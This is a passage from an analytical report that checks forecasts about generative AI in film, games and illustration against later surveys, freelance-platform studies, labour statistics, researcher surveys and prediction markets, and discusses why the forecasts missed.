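The evidence on style is mixed. London told interviewers that AI let his team do things that would have been "prohibitively expensive" by any other method. He also has a recognisable style, which weakens Affleck's view that the tools only imitate, but that style is his own, and he achieved it by directing a team for a year. Edward Saatchi, whose company Fable produced the film, told Takahashi that artistic vision would be the only thing that mattered once everyone had the same tools. Saatchi has a commercial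 interest in the film, but Affleck would probably agree with him.

### Which forecasts are still open

Russo's forecast was roughly right about the direction, but its date was too early on any demanding reading. The first Chinese cinema release came 18 months after his deadline and the first American one 20 months after, so he should have forecast 42 to 44 months instead of 24. Landymore looked back at the forecast in April 2026, in *AI: Endgame*, and found nothing close to an AI-generated blockbuster. That is a tougher test than Russo set, because he never said the film would be a hit. His own example, a competent 90-minute film on request, is still possible but hadn't arrived by December 2026 either.

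Affleck was about right on the direction of AI use in visual effects, since studios are using AI there more than anywhere else and report large savings on particular sequences. He gave no size or date, so only the direction can be checked. The claim that AI would "hammer" the people who do the work is unproven, because film production had fallen steeply for other reasons and some of the generated shots would not have been made without AI.

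His forecast that films would be among the last things replaced has held up so far for features in cinemas, but the microdramas already count against a broader version that includes all filmed drama. The forecast has no due date, so only a clear counterexample could refute it, such as a feature with generated performances that earns as much as an ordinary one. *Gods Don't Give Gifts* wouldn't refute it even if it does well in January, because its performances are human.

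## Illustrators' forecasts of lost work

Illustrators forecast trouble for their own trade, whereas Affleck made his forecast about effects workers. Many illustrators said the trouble had already started. In a British survey from January 2024, 78% of illustrators believed that generative AI would hurt their future income. They gave no amount or date, so there is no set point at which to judge the forecast, but evidence from the nearly three years since shows how much of it has come true.

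### What they had lost and what they expected to lose

The Society of Authors, which represents writers, illustrators and translators in the UK, put the survey to its 12,500 members and other authors and received 787 replies, according to the European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024).

| Illustrators' answers, January 2024 | Share |
|---|---|
| Had used generative AI in their work | 12% |
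| Had used it because a publisher or client asked | 5% |
| Had already lost work because of it | 26% |
| Said it had reduced the value of their income | 37% |
| Expected it to hurt their future income | 78% |

Only the 78% of illustrators who expected generative AI to reduce their income were making a forecast. The 26% that made the headlines is the share who said they had already lost work to it. Even if all of the 37% who said their income had already suffered expected further losses, at least 41% of the illustrators (78 − 37) were predicting a loss they hadn't yet experienced.

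The society's release, reprinted in downthetubes' *Society of Authors survey* (2024), doesn't give the number of illustrators among the 787 respondents. If there were 100, the margin of error on both the 26% and the 78% is eight or nine points. At most 6% of the members replied, and people who had lost work had more reason to reply. The figure for use is also doubtful, because some respondents evidently didn't count brainstorming as work. The society reports that 31% of illustrators and writers had used generative AI for brainstorming, but the share who had used it "in their work" was lower in every one of those groups.

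Earlier surveys asked about worry, which is weaker than a forecast because people can worry about things they think unlikely. The Japan Times (2023) described a May 2023 online survey of nearly 27,000 Japanese creators, including photographers and writers, in which 58.5% were concerned about losing their jobs. One creator had already lost a contract because, the client said, AI could produce pictures instantly. The Australian Society of Authors' *Survey results* (2023) found overwhelming concern among 208 respondents, few of whom used AI tools.

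The most concrete claims came from illustrators in the Chinese games industry. In 2023 the technology magazine Rest of World interviewed some of them, including Amber Yu, a freelancer who used to earn between $430 and $1,000 for a game poster. Harrison Dupré, summarising the story for Futurism, wrote that Yu now mostly got jobs fixing AI-generated drawings, for about a tenth of her old rate. If a fix takes a tenth as long as a poster, her hourly pay is unchanged, but she needs ten times as many jobs to earn as much.

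80 Level, a site for game artists, quotes another of the illustrators, Xu Yingying, who said two people "could potentially do the work that used to be done by 10". That would be 80% less labour, nearly as drastic as Katzenberg's forecast for animation, but Xu was describing what the tools made possible and set no deadline. Kotaku's *Fans Are Already Revolting Against AI* says illustration jobs had reportedly fallen by 70%, but attributes the fall to regulatory setbacks as well as AI, so AI must have caused only part of it, and the size of that part is unknown.

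### What illustrators said two years later

None of the later surveys went back to the same people, and their results range widely.

The Freelance League of Japan surveyed 24,991 creators in October 2025, 54% of them illustrators. Amber V, in *89% of Japanese artists consider generative AI "a serious threat"*, reports that about 12% had earned less because of generative AI, while 93% were worried about losing present or future work. According to bne IntelliNews' *Japanese artist earnings drop as generative AI rises*, 9.3% had lost between 10% and 50% of their income and 2.7% more than half.

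A smaller Japanese survey, conducted by the newspaper Nikkei and the Freelance Association in March and April 2026, found more harm among about 300 visual creators. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact* reports that generative AI had reduced income for 22% of them in the past year and raised it for 9%, while 49% saw no change. A fifth of those whose income fell, or about 4% of all respondents, had lost at least half their sales.

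Western artists reported much heavier losses. Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026), in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, surveyed 378 artists between October 2025 and January 2026, most of them in North America and Europe. They checked portfolios or other evidence that the artists recruited online were professionals. Of the artists surveyed, 54% said generative AI had reduced their income and 61% reported disruption to their employment or business. In Creative Boom's *Illustrator pricing in 2026* (2026), roughly 60% of about 403 illustrators said AI had affected their work or income in the past year.

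| Survey | Respondents | Effect they blamed on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Society of Authors, January 2024 | Illustrators among 787 authors | 37% had lost income |
| Freelance League of Japan, October 2025 | 24,991 creators | 12% had lost income |
| Jiang and colleagues, winter 2025–26 | 378 visual artists | 54% had lost income |
| Nikkei, spring 2026 | About 300 visual creators | 22% had lost income in the past year |
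| Creative Boom, 2026 | About 403 illustrators | About 60% affected, 12% not |

Recruitment probably explains much of the gap between 12% and 54%. Jiang and colleagues found most of their artists by asking people in the first author's social network to share the survey on sites such as Bluesky and Tumblr. Nearly all respondents (99%) disliked generative AI, and 92% disliked it strongly. Jiang and colleagues warn that a survey about AI's effects on work may attract people with strong negative views. The Japanese league's survey has a similar problem, but its 25,000 respondents are less likely to have come mostly from one social network.

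Creative Boom's question has a different weakness, because "affected" can mean helped. About a third of respondents chose "significantly". Creative Boom's wording suggests this was a third of the 60%, but the shares it reports for each branch of the trade, which range from 24% to 40%, fit only if it was a third of all respondents.

The most quoted British source, *Brave New World?*, includes some figures that are two years old. Five creators' organisations, including the Association of Illustrators, published the report in January 2026, and The Independent highlighted its finding that nearly a third of illustrators had lost commissions or had projects cancelled because of generative AI. The Association of Photographers' *Brave New World?* (2026) explains that the report draws on recent surveys by the five organisations. The report's figures for the Society of Authors' illustrators are 37%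 and 26%, according to Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Creative Industries Call for an AI Regulatory Framework*, and these are identical to the results from January 2024. Treating them as new data would suggest that nothing had changed in two years.

These organisations are also campaigning. The photographers' release says members' income is "down by 142%", which is impossible unless their income is now negative. In a statement carried by Creative Boom's *Brave New World?*, the chief executive of the Association of Illustrators called on the government to act. The association has since begun a new survey, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, and tells illustrators that it will use the answers in campaigning and in talks with government. It also asks unaffected illustrators to reply, but everyone who responds will know which answers help its campaign.

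Across the surveys, between an eighth and a little over half of illustrators believe AI has reduced their income. Even in the sample most hostile to AI, the share is well below the 78% who expected this. But clients who stop calling rarely explain why, so some illustrators will wrongly blame AI for a slow year, and others will have lost work to it without knowing.

### Which commissions went, and which stayed

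Fees haven't collapsed across the trade. In Creative Boom's survey, 42% of respondents had raised their rates in the past year, though 18% had never raised them. The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025* (2025), which covers a survey of about 1,500 illustrators, reports that median earnings were rising for full-time illustrators in the US and UK and falling for part-timers. The survey's author, Darren Di Lieto, thought children's publishing still looked strong.

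The losses seem concentrated in simple, anonymous work. An illustrator in the Nikkei survey said companies had started using AI for generic icons and simple designs. However, 24% of the respondents had clients who asked them to prove they hadn't used it. An illustrator in Jiang and colleagues' study said publishing clients strictly forbade AI while advertising clients were less strict, and another warned that art directors would blacklist anyone caught using it.

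Few Western illustrators have taken up the tools. The share who had used generative AI was 12% in January 2024 and 15% in Jiang and colleagues' sample two years later. The 15% covers personal use of any kind, and only 12% of that sample had ever used image generators. Some of those did so because a boss or client pushed them, much as the game artists told GDC. Low-cost freelancers elsewhere can't afford to refuse the tools, or don't want to. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers. Of the 11 in design and media, 10 used AI and 7 said it was replacing human work. One of them, Mostafizur Rahman, said AI took at most 15 minutes to make a logo that used to take three to five days.

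Unlike most of the other forecasters, most illustrators were predicting the effects of other people's adoption of AI, so their own reluctance to use it did not protect them from losing work.

### What happened on freelance platforms

Researchers can avoid the illustrators' guesses about cause by using records from online marketplaces. Most use a method called difference-in-differences. They take a kind of work that a new tool affects and a kind it doesn't, and compare how each changed when the tool came out:

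effect = (affected work after − before) − (unaffected work after − before)

If job posts for logos fall by 10% while posts for video editing rise by 5%, the estimated effect is −15 percentage points. This estimate is valid only if posts for both kinds of work would have followed the same trend without AI.

*Who Is AI Replacing?*, by Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, has the largest estimate for images, a 17% fall in posts for image-creation jobs on a large freelancing platform after image generators appeared. The data covered 1.4 million posts from July 2021 to July 2023, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*.

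Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, in which Hui, Reshef and Zhou summarise their own study of the freelance platform Upwork, reports a much smaller effect. Freelancers in work exposed to image generators, such as graphic design, got about 2% fewer contracts a month and earned about 5% less than those in less exposed work. The effect was still growing when the data ended, only six to eight months after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney launched in early 2022, so the study does not cover the effect of later tools.

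An appendix to *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023), which is also about online labour markets, reports little effect on image work. It suggests that the image tools of the time weren't general or powerful enough to affect many kinds of job.

Job posts can fall 17% while contracts fall 2%. Suppose clients post 100 jobs and hire for 50 of them. If 17 posts disappear, but 16 of them would never have led to a hire, contracts fall from 50 to 49. Freelancers may also quit the platform, which leaves more work for those who stay. Contracts and earnings reflect an illustrator's income better than posts do, so the smaller estimate is the better guide to the early damage.

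A later study of Upwork, Siddiq and Zhang's *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (2026), used the text of freelancers' profiles and their hourly rates to predict which freelancers clients would choose. In job categories more exposed to AI, skills and experience mattered less after ChatGPT's release and price mattered more. This fits Hui, Reshef and Zhou's finding that the freelancers with the best records lost the most work. Their higher fees had depended on a visible difference in quality, which AI reduced.

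Upwork's *In-Demand Skills 2026* states that image and video generators haven't decreased demand for illustration skills. Upwork makes money when people hire freelancers on its site, so it has a financial incentive to reach that conclusion. The claim could still be true of the number of jobs, since clients can hire as many illustrators as before while paying them less.

### China's commission market after the leak

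Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, found what looks like good news for illustrators. On 6 October 2022, hackers leaked the model behind NovelAI, a paid service that generated anime-style pictures. The model spread quickly in China, where people had had little access to such tools. It could draw only anime, so the researchers compared anime character commissions with wallpaper commissions on a leading Chinese art platform, using 197,068 records from January 2022 to February 2023.

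Anime prices fell by 64%, orders rose by 121% and total revenue rose by 56%. Artists who had joined the platform before the leak won 97% of the later orders. Most of the growth came from cheap personal orders, while commercial orders stayed about level.

The reported 56% gain in revenue doesn't fit the reported changes in price and orders. If prices fell to 36% of their old level and orders rose to 221%, revenue would have fallen by about 20% (0.36 × 2.21 ≈ 0.80). The researchers estimated the three effects separately, so the figures need not match exactly, but a gap this large makes the 56% gain doubtful. Even if the gain is right, the artists had to fill more than twice as many orders to earn it.

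The study also provides little evidence about the game illustrators. Its data end in February 2023, the month Amber Yu started receiving fewer commissions, according to 80 Level. Her customers were game companies, a different market from private customers ordering cheap portraits of favourite characters, and orders can grow in one market while they fall in the other.

### Stock pictures and fan art

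The longest follow-up concerns stock images, the ready-made pictures that publishers and advertisers license. In December 2022 a large marketplace began to accept AI-generated images if sellers labelled them, but kept them out of certain markets, such as images with brand names. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) uses those markets as a comparison group. Every picture on the platform has the same price, and the artist receives 33%, so any damage had to show up in the number of sales.

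In newer estimates from *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026), total sales rose by 82%, but sales of pictures made without AI fell by 28%, and the number of active artists who didn't use AI fell by 29%. The 2025 paper's estimate of the fall in artists was around 23%. Low-quality artists seem to have been the most likely to leave.

Sales and the number of artists fell by about the same proportion, so average sales per artist barely changed. But if the artists who left had sold less than average, those who stayed must have lost sales too. For example, if the departing 29% had made 15% of sales, the rest went from 85% of the old total to 72%, a loss of about 15%. A survey of working illustrators in 2026 would include that loss but miss the people who had left, which is one reason the later surveys may understate the harm.

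Kim, Jin and Lee studied Pixiv, a site for anime and manga art, in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (2026). After a prominent image generator launched, illustrators who didn't rely on AI posted significantly less, and their pictures got fewer bookmarks. The decline was steepest for those who drew the characters that AI users generated most. Comic artists were less affected, probably because a comic has to look consistent from panel to panel, and film-makers had the same difficulty with AI-generated feature films. Attention on Pixiv brings in customers, though posting there isn't the same as selling.

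### Why official statistics show so little

US data show nothing like this. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2026) compares artistic occupations by how far language models could do or assist with their tasks. Musical composers scored about 0.70 out of 1, special effects artists and animators 0.54, and dancers 0.04. If AI were destroying artists' livelihoods, the occupations with high scores should have fallen behind those with low scores after 2022.

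Illustrators' forecasts of lost work mostly didn't come true. In the Gallup essay *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, Makridis reports that wages in occupations more exposed to AI followed about the same path as in the others between 2017 and 2024. Some exposed occupations had weaker job growth in 2023, but the differences were modest. Census Bureau data, which include freelancers, show that exposed artists' earnings rose slightly in relative terms in 2023, but this gain faded in 2024.

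This is the best evidence against the illustrators' forecasts, because it includes freelancers. But like one of Otis's ratings, the exposure score covers only language models, so an occupation badly affected by image generators could end up in the comparison group, which would hide the effect. The data also stop in 2024, before the tools of 2025 and 2026.

Hours worked by artists exposed to generative AI rose from 2022 and stayed higher, while their earnings barely changed. Makridis suggests, in a piece for the Association for Cultural Economics International, that artists may be doing more revisions and experiments without extra pay. A freelancer who earns the same for 10% more hours is paid about 9% less per hour. Similarly, 33% of the artists Jiang and colleagues studied reported that clients or bosses now expected faster work.

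Payroll counts are even worse for this purpose because they leave out freelancers. A group of 1,000 craft and fine artists, the category that includes illustrators, would typically have 420 employees and 580 freelancers. If employers added ten jobs and every freelancer lost a fifth of their commissions but kept working, payroll employment would rise by 2.4%, and a count that included freelancers would rise by 1%. Neither figure would show that more than half the group had lost work.

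Broad categories can also hide losses when other jobs in them grow. If illustrators hold a fifth of the jobs in an occupation and lose a fifth of those jobs, while jobs for the potters and sculptors in the rest of the category grow by 5%, total employment doesn't change. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' ten-year projections for these occupations include the self-employed, but those published in 2023 and 2024 run to 2032 and 2033, and they too forecast the number of jobs, not their pay.

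### The trend before AI

Illustrators had good reason to expect lower incomes even without AI. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, found that UK visual artists' median income from self-employment was £12,500 in 2023, 47.5% lower in real terms than in 2010. Income fell by an average of almost 5% a year, and image generators were available for only the last year or two of that period. An artist who extended this trend would have expected a further fall of about 14% by the end of 2026.

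Amy Thomas and Arthur Ehlinger, who led the study, say in the University of Glasgow's *Research into artists' earnings reveals falling incomes and significant pay disparities* that many factors besides AI, old and new, affect how artists get paid. So many of the illustrators who told the Society of Authors that AI would reduce what they earned were probably right that their income would fall, but only partly right that AI would be the cause.

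### Freelancers were closer to the truth than employees

The forecast was about right on direction for freelance illustrators. Image generators reduced demand for human work on Upwork and in stock images, and freelancers with simple, generic commissions have probably fared worst. The 78% figure is too high so far, since the highest share reported to have lost income to AI in any later survey is 54%. But the forecast has no deadline, and 49% of the Nikkei respondents expect to earn less within three years. The illustrators didn't predict how large the losses would be, so that part can't be scored. They were partly right about the cause, since AI took some of the work, but incomes were already falling.

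Artists have so far lost fewer salaried jobs than they feared. US wages and employment in exposed artistic occupations held up through 2024, and Otis College's later figures for California show a similar pattern. Adobe's *The Future of Creative Work* found that US job postings for dedicated creative roles had risen, although Adobe sells AI tools to people in those roles. Some salaried artists have lost their jobs, including an art director who wrote in response to Jiang and colleagues, "They fired me". Xu's forecast for Chinese game studios could still prove correct, because none of these statistics cover China.

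## Why the forecasts missed, and whether other forecasters did better

Freelance illustrators, who were predicting what their clients would do, made more accurate forecasts than most of the other practitioners. Game developers and entertainment executives were describing their own workplaces, which ought to be easier, but their plans implied far more adoption than followed. How badly they did depends on what other forecasts were possible at the time.

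### Scored against no change

A skill score compares a forecast's error with the error of a baseline, in this case the no-change forecast:

skill = 1 − (forecast error / baseline error)

A perfect forecast scores 1. A forecast that does as well as assuming nothing will change scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

| Case | Start | Implied forecast | Outcome | Forecast error | Baseline error | Skill |
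|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games, published figures | 49% | 64% | 52% | 12 | 3 | −3 |
| Games, counting users GDC's old way | 49% | 64% | about 58% | 6 | 9 | +0.3 |
| CVL's executives against film and sound firms | 25% | 72% | 43% | 29 | 18 | −0.6 |
| CVL's executives against very large firms | 25% | 72% | 50–60% | 22 to 12 | 25 to 35 | +0.1 to +0.7 |

Both groups did worse than someone who assumed no change if we use the published figures, but better if we use the alternative estimates in the table, which are about as defensible.

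An implied forecast's skill score depends only on the conversion rate, c, which is the share of would-be adopters who adopted. If P percentage points of respondents meant to adopt, the forecast error is (1 − c) × P and the baseline error is c × P, so the skill score is 2 − 1/c. This is positive only if c is above 50%. In the published figures, c was 20% in games and 38% in film.

The games score is also sensitive to sampling error because its baseline error is so small. Within GDC's margin of error, workplace use could have risen by nearly six points or by almost nothing, which puts the score anywhere from −0.6 to a huge negative number. The forecast implied by developers' 2025 answers can't be scored, because workplace use didn't change the next year and the formula would divide by zero.

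These two cases are too rough to show that practitioners are bad forecasters. GDC's respondents also never said that every interested workplace would adopt the tools, which was an assumption made in the calculation. When the Census Bureau asked US firms for an actual forecast, they scored about 0.8 across the four national checks, but −0.4 in early 2024, when adoption was barely changing.

Katzenberg's forecast would score above zero only if the labour on an animated film had fallen by more than 45%, and nothing suggests that it has.

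### What AI researchers expected of songs and novels

Researchers who build AI systems have also forecast creative work. Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), following similar surveys in 2016 and 2022. They asked when each of 39 tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in under a year, whether or not any lab would choose to. These are forecasts of capability, so they can be compared with Joe Russo's prediction of a generated film but not with GDC's adoption figures.

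Three of the tasks were creative. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* lists the dates below, the median years in which researchers saw an even chance of success.

| Task | 2016 survey | 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2026 | 2029 |
| Compose a song that experienced listeners can't tell from a particular artist's new one | 2026 | 2027 |
| Write fiction good enough for the New York Times best-seller list | 2046 | 2032 |

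In the 2023 survey, researchers gave AI at least an even chance of being able to imitate a popular musician by 2028. AI Impacts, the group behind the surveys, estimated that AI would be able to write best-selling fiction by around 2030.

*Dream machine* (2026), a paper on AI and the creative economy, reports that an AI-generated track took the No. 1 spot on Billboard's Afrobeats chart from the singer Tyla in May 2026. However, an unusually large share of its streams came from automated traffic, and topping a genre chart is easier than entering the national one. If this success counts, the 2016 panel was about right and the 2022 panel's date of 2029 was three years too late. If the forecasts require a Top 40 place earned from human listeners, the 2029 date could still prove right.

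The imitation task is harder to judge. Sienna Rose, an AI artist, drew millions of Spotify streams in late 2025, and the BBC ran a feature asking who or what she was. Many casual listeners evidently couldn't tell she was AI, but the task requires imitating a specific artist well enough to fool experienced listeners.

Across all the tasks, the researchers' record is mixed, and the later panel did worse. Alexander graded the 2016 forecasts and found that six milestones came later than predicted and six came earlier. In the 2022 survey, nine milestones came earlier than predicted and none came later. About three months after that survey closed, ChatGPT alone met five milestones that the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years. So the researchers mostly expected capabilities to arrive later than they did, in the same period when film-makers expected them too early.

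Alexander suspects that the good 2016 result was partly luck. He thinks people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever the current year is. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted dates, including the one for the Top 40 song, moved later by a median of three years. Practitioners may have done the same. Russo said two years and Katzenberg said three, and both are short enough to sound exciting without sounding absurd.

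The researchers' dates are unstable in other ways. In the 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress*, researchers forecast an AI-written best-seller for 2034. The paper gives the 2016 survey's date as 2059, 13 years later than Alexander's figure. The dates also depend on how the question is worded. In 2023, researchers asked for the year that matched a given probability expected machines to outperform people at every task in 17 years, while those asked for the probability by a given year expected it in 34.

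AI researchers, like the practitioners, apparently underestimated how soon AI would write code. According to *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, AI moved faster than the 2016 panel expected in text and code, and slower in game playing and robotics. The a16z investors and CVL's managers also ranked code too low.

### What forecasting platforms expected of films

Hobbyist and professional forecasters have bet on films directly. One market on Manifold, a site where users trade with play money, is about whether AI will be able to turn a prompt into a complete, high-quality film by early 2028. Its example is a 120-minute Star Trek and Star Wars crossover roughly comparable to a big-budget studio film. The AI doesn't have to be available to the public, so this market is also about capability.

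Manifold traders put the chance at 38% in May 2025, a month after Russo's deadline passed. By April 2026 it had fallen to 26%, and many commenters were arguing about OpenAI's closure of Sora. One trader, apparently an AI agent, put the true chance at 12–15%, arguing that no system could keep a story coherent for even five minutes. Another pointed out that OpenAI had closed an expensive app and hadn't necessarily stopped its research. That was the better argument, because a product can lose money while the technology improves. The traders who sold on the news were using a business decision to predict technical progress. Film-makers had similarly confused the two when they predicted business changes from what the technology could do.

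How a market defined a film affected its forecast about as much as anything the traders knew. In September 2024, traders gave a 68% chance on Manifold's *In 2028, will an AI be able to generate a full low-quality movie*, which used *The Room*, a famously bad film, as its standard. Manifold's *When will the first completely AI-made feature-length movie be released?* is much stricter. An AI has to write any script and make every image and sound without actors, and the result has to match a 2022 Hollywood film that cost more than $100 million. *Gods Don't Give Gifts* would not qualify because of its voices, even if it met the other requirements.

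Feature-length AI films are no longer rare. Patton (2026), in *The Company Behind AI Film 'Hell Grind' Wants to Teach You How*, reports on a free academy that shares the prompts behind such films. But those films took many prompts, and Manifold's main question is about a film made from a single prompt.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked about release, which is closer to adoption. Its forecasters gave a 1% chance that a major streaming service would release an AI-generated film or episode before September 2023, and none did. The deadline was so near that a forecast of no change would also have been right.

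Alexander also cites an analysis of Metaculus, a forecasting site that gives more weight to users with good records. The analysis covered 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. The site beat a simple rule based on how often similar events had happened, by a score of 1.25 on all questions and 0.88 on the AI ones. Alexander calls the AI advantage about half as big, but 0.88 is 70% of 1.25. Metaculus may have asked harder questions about AI, so this is weak evidence that AI is harder to forecast than other subjects.

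The platforms were more sceptical about films than Russo was, and so far their forecasts look more accurate. None of these questions covered how many studios would use generative AI, so there is no evidence that outsiders would have forecast adoption better than game developers or film executives did.

### People do less than they plan to

The simplest explanation for the missed adoption forecasts is that people overstate what they will do. Market researchers have long known that people buy new products less often than they say they will, especially when the purchase is far off. The conversion rates fit that pattern, at 20% for GDC's interested workplaces, 32% for firms that told the Census Bureau in early 2024 that they would start using AI, and 38% for CVL's companies.

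A forecaster could have corrected for this by assuming that 32% of would-be adopters would follow through. For games, that gives 49 + 0.32 × 15, or about 54%, against an outcome of 52%. For film, it gives 25 + 0.32 × 47, or about 40%, against 43%. Both beat the no-change forecast. However, the Census rate wasn't known until late 2024, and the three rates cover periods from six months to about two years, so their similarity may be a coincidence. Assuming that about a third of would-be adopters will follow through is still a better starting guess than assuming they all will.

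Overstated intentions don't explain why US firms' forecasts were about right in 2025, or why firms in finance and professional services then forecast too little growth. Firms seem to get better at predicting their AI use once they know what they would use it for. Overstated intentions also don't explain the forecasts by Katzenberg and Russo, who weren't describing their own plans.

Attitudes may be an even worse guide to AI use than plans. *Voices of Freelance Professional Writers on AI* (2025) found that writers who used AI felt just as threatened by it as writers who didn't. The pattern looks similar in games, where personal use in GDC's surveys rose from 31% to 36% between 2024 and January 2026 even as the share of respondents with a negative view of AI's impact nearly tripled.

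### Who gains from a high forecast

Many of the forecasters stood to gain from AI adoption. Katzenberg invests in AI animation companies, a16z invests in AI for games, and Google sells AI to studios. Russo sits on the boards of several AI companies. Landymore reports that in 2025 Russo explained Hollywood's limited use of AI by saying that "people are afraid" and don't understand it. That explanation is convenient for him because it blames the customers.

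It is hard to test whether interests biased the forecasts, because groups with opposing interests may all gain from high numbers and so make the same error. A large estimate of disrupted jobs helps unions and artists' groups argue for protection, and a large estimate of savings helps a vendor make a sale. CVL's sponsors and Google wanted very different policies, but both published high figures.

Forecasters' interests probably explain which forecasts became famous better than they explain who got them wrong. Affleck most clearly went against his interests, since he owned an AI film company when he said that films would be among the last things AI replaced. Most of the developers GDC surveyed also had nothing to gain from calling their workplace "interested". The executives Bain consulted were mostly doubtful about savings, but Bain put "more than half of video game development" in the headline.

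Any collection of well-known predictions will therefore include too many bold ones. This applies to the seven tested here, because a forecast can be checked only if it gives a striking number or a near date, and cautious people tend to give neither.

### A good demonstration isn't a working production

Forecasters often see a tool at its best and assume it will work that well every day. In February 2024, when OpenAI first showed Sora, a trader betting against Manifold's film market commented on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, that the picture quality was very good but people sank into the ground and changed clothes mid-scene. The trader expected these flaws to get far worse with several characters and assumed OpenAI had tuned the system for "a flashy announcement over practicality".

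The arithmetic supports the trader. If a generator gets 99% of shots right, a ten-shot demonstration will probably look flawless (0.99^10 is about 90%). A film with 1,000 shots will have about ten bad ones, and somebody has to watch all 1,000 to find them. Otis College calls this checking and correcting the "automation tax", but is inconsistent about how long it will last. It says in one place that better models won't fix the underlying problem, which is how the models work, and in another that the tax will keep falling. A continued fall seems more likely, given how quickly the tools have improved.

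Controlled experiments have a similar limit. SIEPR describes a call centre where an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% overall and by 30% among novices, but not at all among the most skilled staff. Katzenberg was talking about world-class animation, which employs highly skilled people. If the same pattern holds there, the average gain from an experiment would overstate what a top studio can expect.

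This explanation fits the forecasts by Katzenberg and Russo, Lionsgate's three-hour anime conversion and the a16z investors' 120-to-1 saving on concept art. It doesn't fit coding, where the investors saw impressive demonstrations and still expected too little. It also doesn't fit China's microdramas, which went from almost no AI to almost all AI in about a year, and whose viewers apparently don't mind if a character's jacket changes colour in a $3,000 serial.

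### Organisations change slowly

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the speed of human and organisational change limits AI's effects on society more than its capabilities do. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. In their example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier argued for treating AI as a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

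SIEPR notes that companies bought personal computers throughout the 1980s but saw no measurable gains until the late 1990s, after they had also paid for new software, retrained staff and reorganised their work. A film studio would have to make similar changes to get a 90% saving, because its schedules, contracts and departments are all built around people drawing the pictures.

Neely (2026) applies the argument to ordinary companies in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*. He blames approval chains, procurement rules and risk frameworks, some of which exist for good reasons and some out of habit. He concedes that companies that redesign these rules in a hurry may scrap controls they later find they need.

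The games data count against his version, because many more companies allowed the tools in January 2026 than in 2024, but personal use rose only a little. Very large firms, which have the longest approval chains, also use AI more than small ones. That may be because they have more departments, and a firm counts as a user if any one department uses AI.

Critics reject the comparison with earlier technologies altogether. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suggests that the comparison appeals to people mainly because they want it to be true. SIEPR objects more specifically that firms are adopting AI unusually fast and that it affects many kinds of white-collar work at once. The share of new Steam games declaring AI use rose from 12% to 42% in two years, which gives the critics some support.

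Both sides can be right about different parts of the creative industries. A solo developer can add AI images to a game in an afternoon without asking anybody, and a publisher that used to pay a freelancer for generic icons can stop commissioning them without reorganising. But a studio with 500 employees has to change contracts, pipelines and job descriptions. Slow organisations may therefore protect employees much more than freelancers, which would explain why illustrators' fears were closer to the truth for freelancers.

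### Audiences and workers resist

Workers can also slow adoption by not cooperating. Otis College notes that a company can buy an AI platform, but the people doing the work decide whether it produces anything. A believer will keep adjusting a prompt, while a sceptic may drop the tool after two failures, and managers often can't tell who was right. Otis considers the resistance rational, since its interviewees saw that when they worked faster, employers asked for more work.

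Audiences resist in a different way, by losing interest in AI work or turning against it. According to *Dream machine*, AI musicians reach the charts and make money, but none has become a star, because interest fades when the news coverage does. TechRadar's *We don't see AI as a replacement for human actors* describes film audiences turning against AI just as Hollywood invests in it, but this is a journalist's impression. The poor box office of *Sanxingdui: Future Past* is firmer evidence of resistance, although many films made without AI also flop.

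Forecasters who considered only what the tools could do would have missed people's resistance to them. That resistance could explain Larian's retreat from AI concept art and why only about one in seven Western illustrators use the tools. It is a weaker explanation for games as a whole, where hostility has grown greatly since 2024 but use has risen anyway. Some people use AI because they are told to, and others dislike it but need to finish on time. Hostility may have slowed growth, but GDC's surveys can't show how fast use would have grown without it.

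Resistance also failed to help the illustrators themselves, because they weren't the ones deciding.

### Hidden use

If many people hide their AI use, adoption is higher than the surveys show and the forecasts were better than they look. Among the freelance writers in *Voices of Freelance Professional Writers on AI*, 64% would disclose their use without a formal policy, so up to 36% might not.

For games, the forecast could have been right with a fairly small amount of hidden use. In 2025, GDC found that 52% of respondents reported generative AI use at their workplace. If a quarter of the other 48% were wrong about their own workplaces, true use was 64%, exactly matching the implied forecast. If one in eleven was wrong, true use was about 56.5%, and the forecast was as accurate as the no-change baseline.

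However, people were hiding their use in 2024 as well. If one in eleven non-reporters was wrong in both years, use rose from about 54% to 56%, and the forecast does no better than before. The forecast could be right only if hiding had become more common. The share of respondents who didn't know whether their company used AI nearly doubled between 2025 and January 2026, which suggests it might have. But GDC changed the question that year, so the rise may come from the wording.

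CVL's implied 72% for film would be right only if about half of the firms that reported no AI use were using it. That seems too many, even if some accountants filled in the Census forms without knowing whether the editors used AI. Secrecy can't explain Katzenberg's miss at all, because a studio could hide its tools but would have trouble hiding a budget that had fallen by more than half.

### Too early, or wrong?

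The best defence of the high forecasts is that three years is too short a time to judge them. Computers took more than a decade to show up in productivity statistics, and some cautious dates that AI researchers gave in 2022 soon proved too late. The cinema releases Russo forecast did arrive, 18 to 20 months late, and the other forecasts may also come true late.

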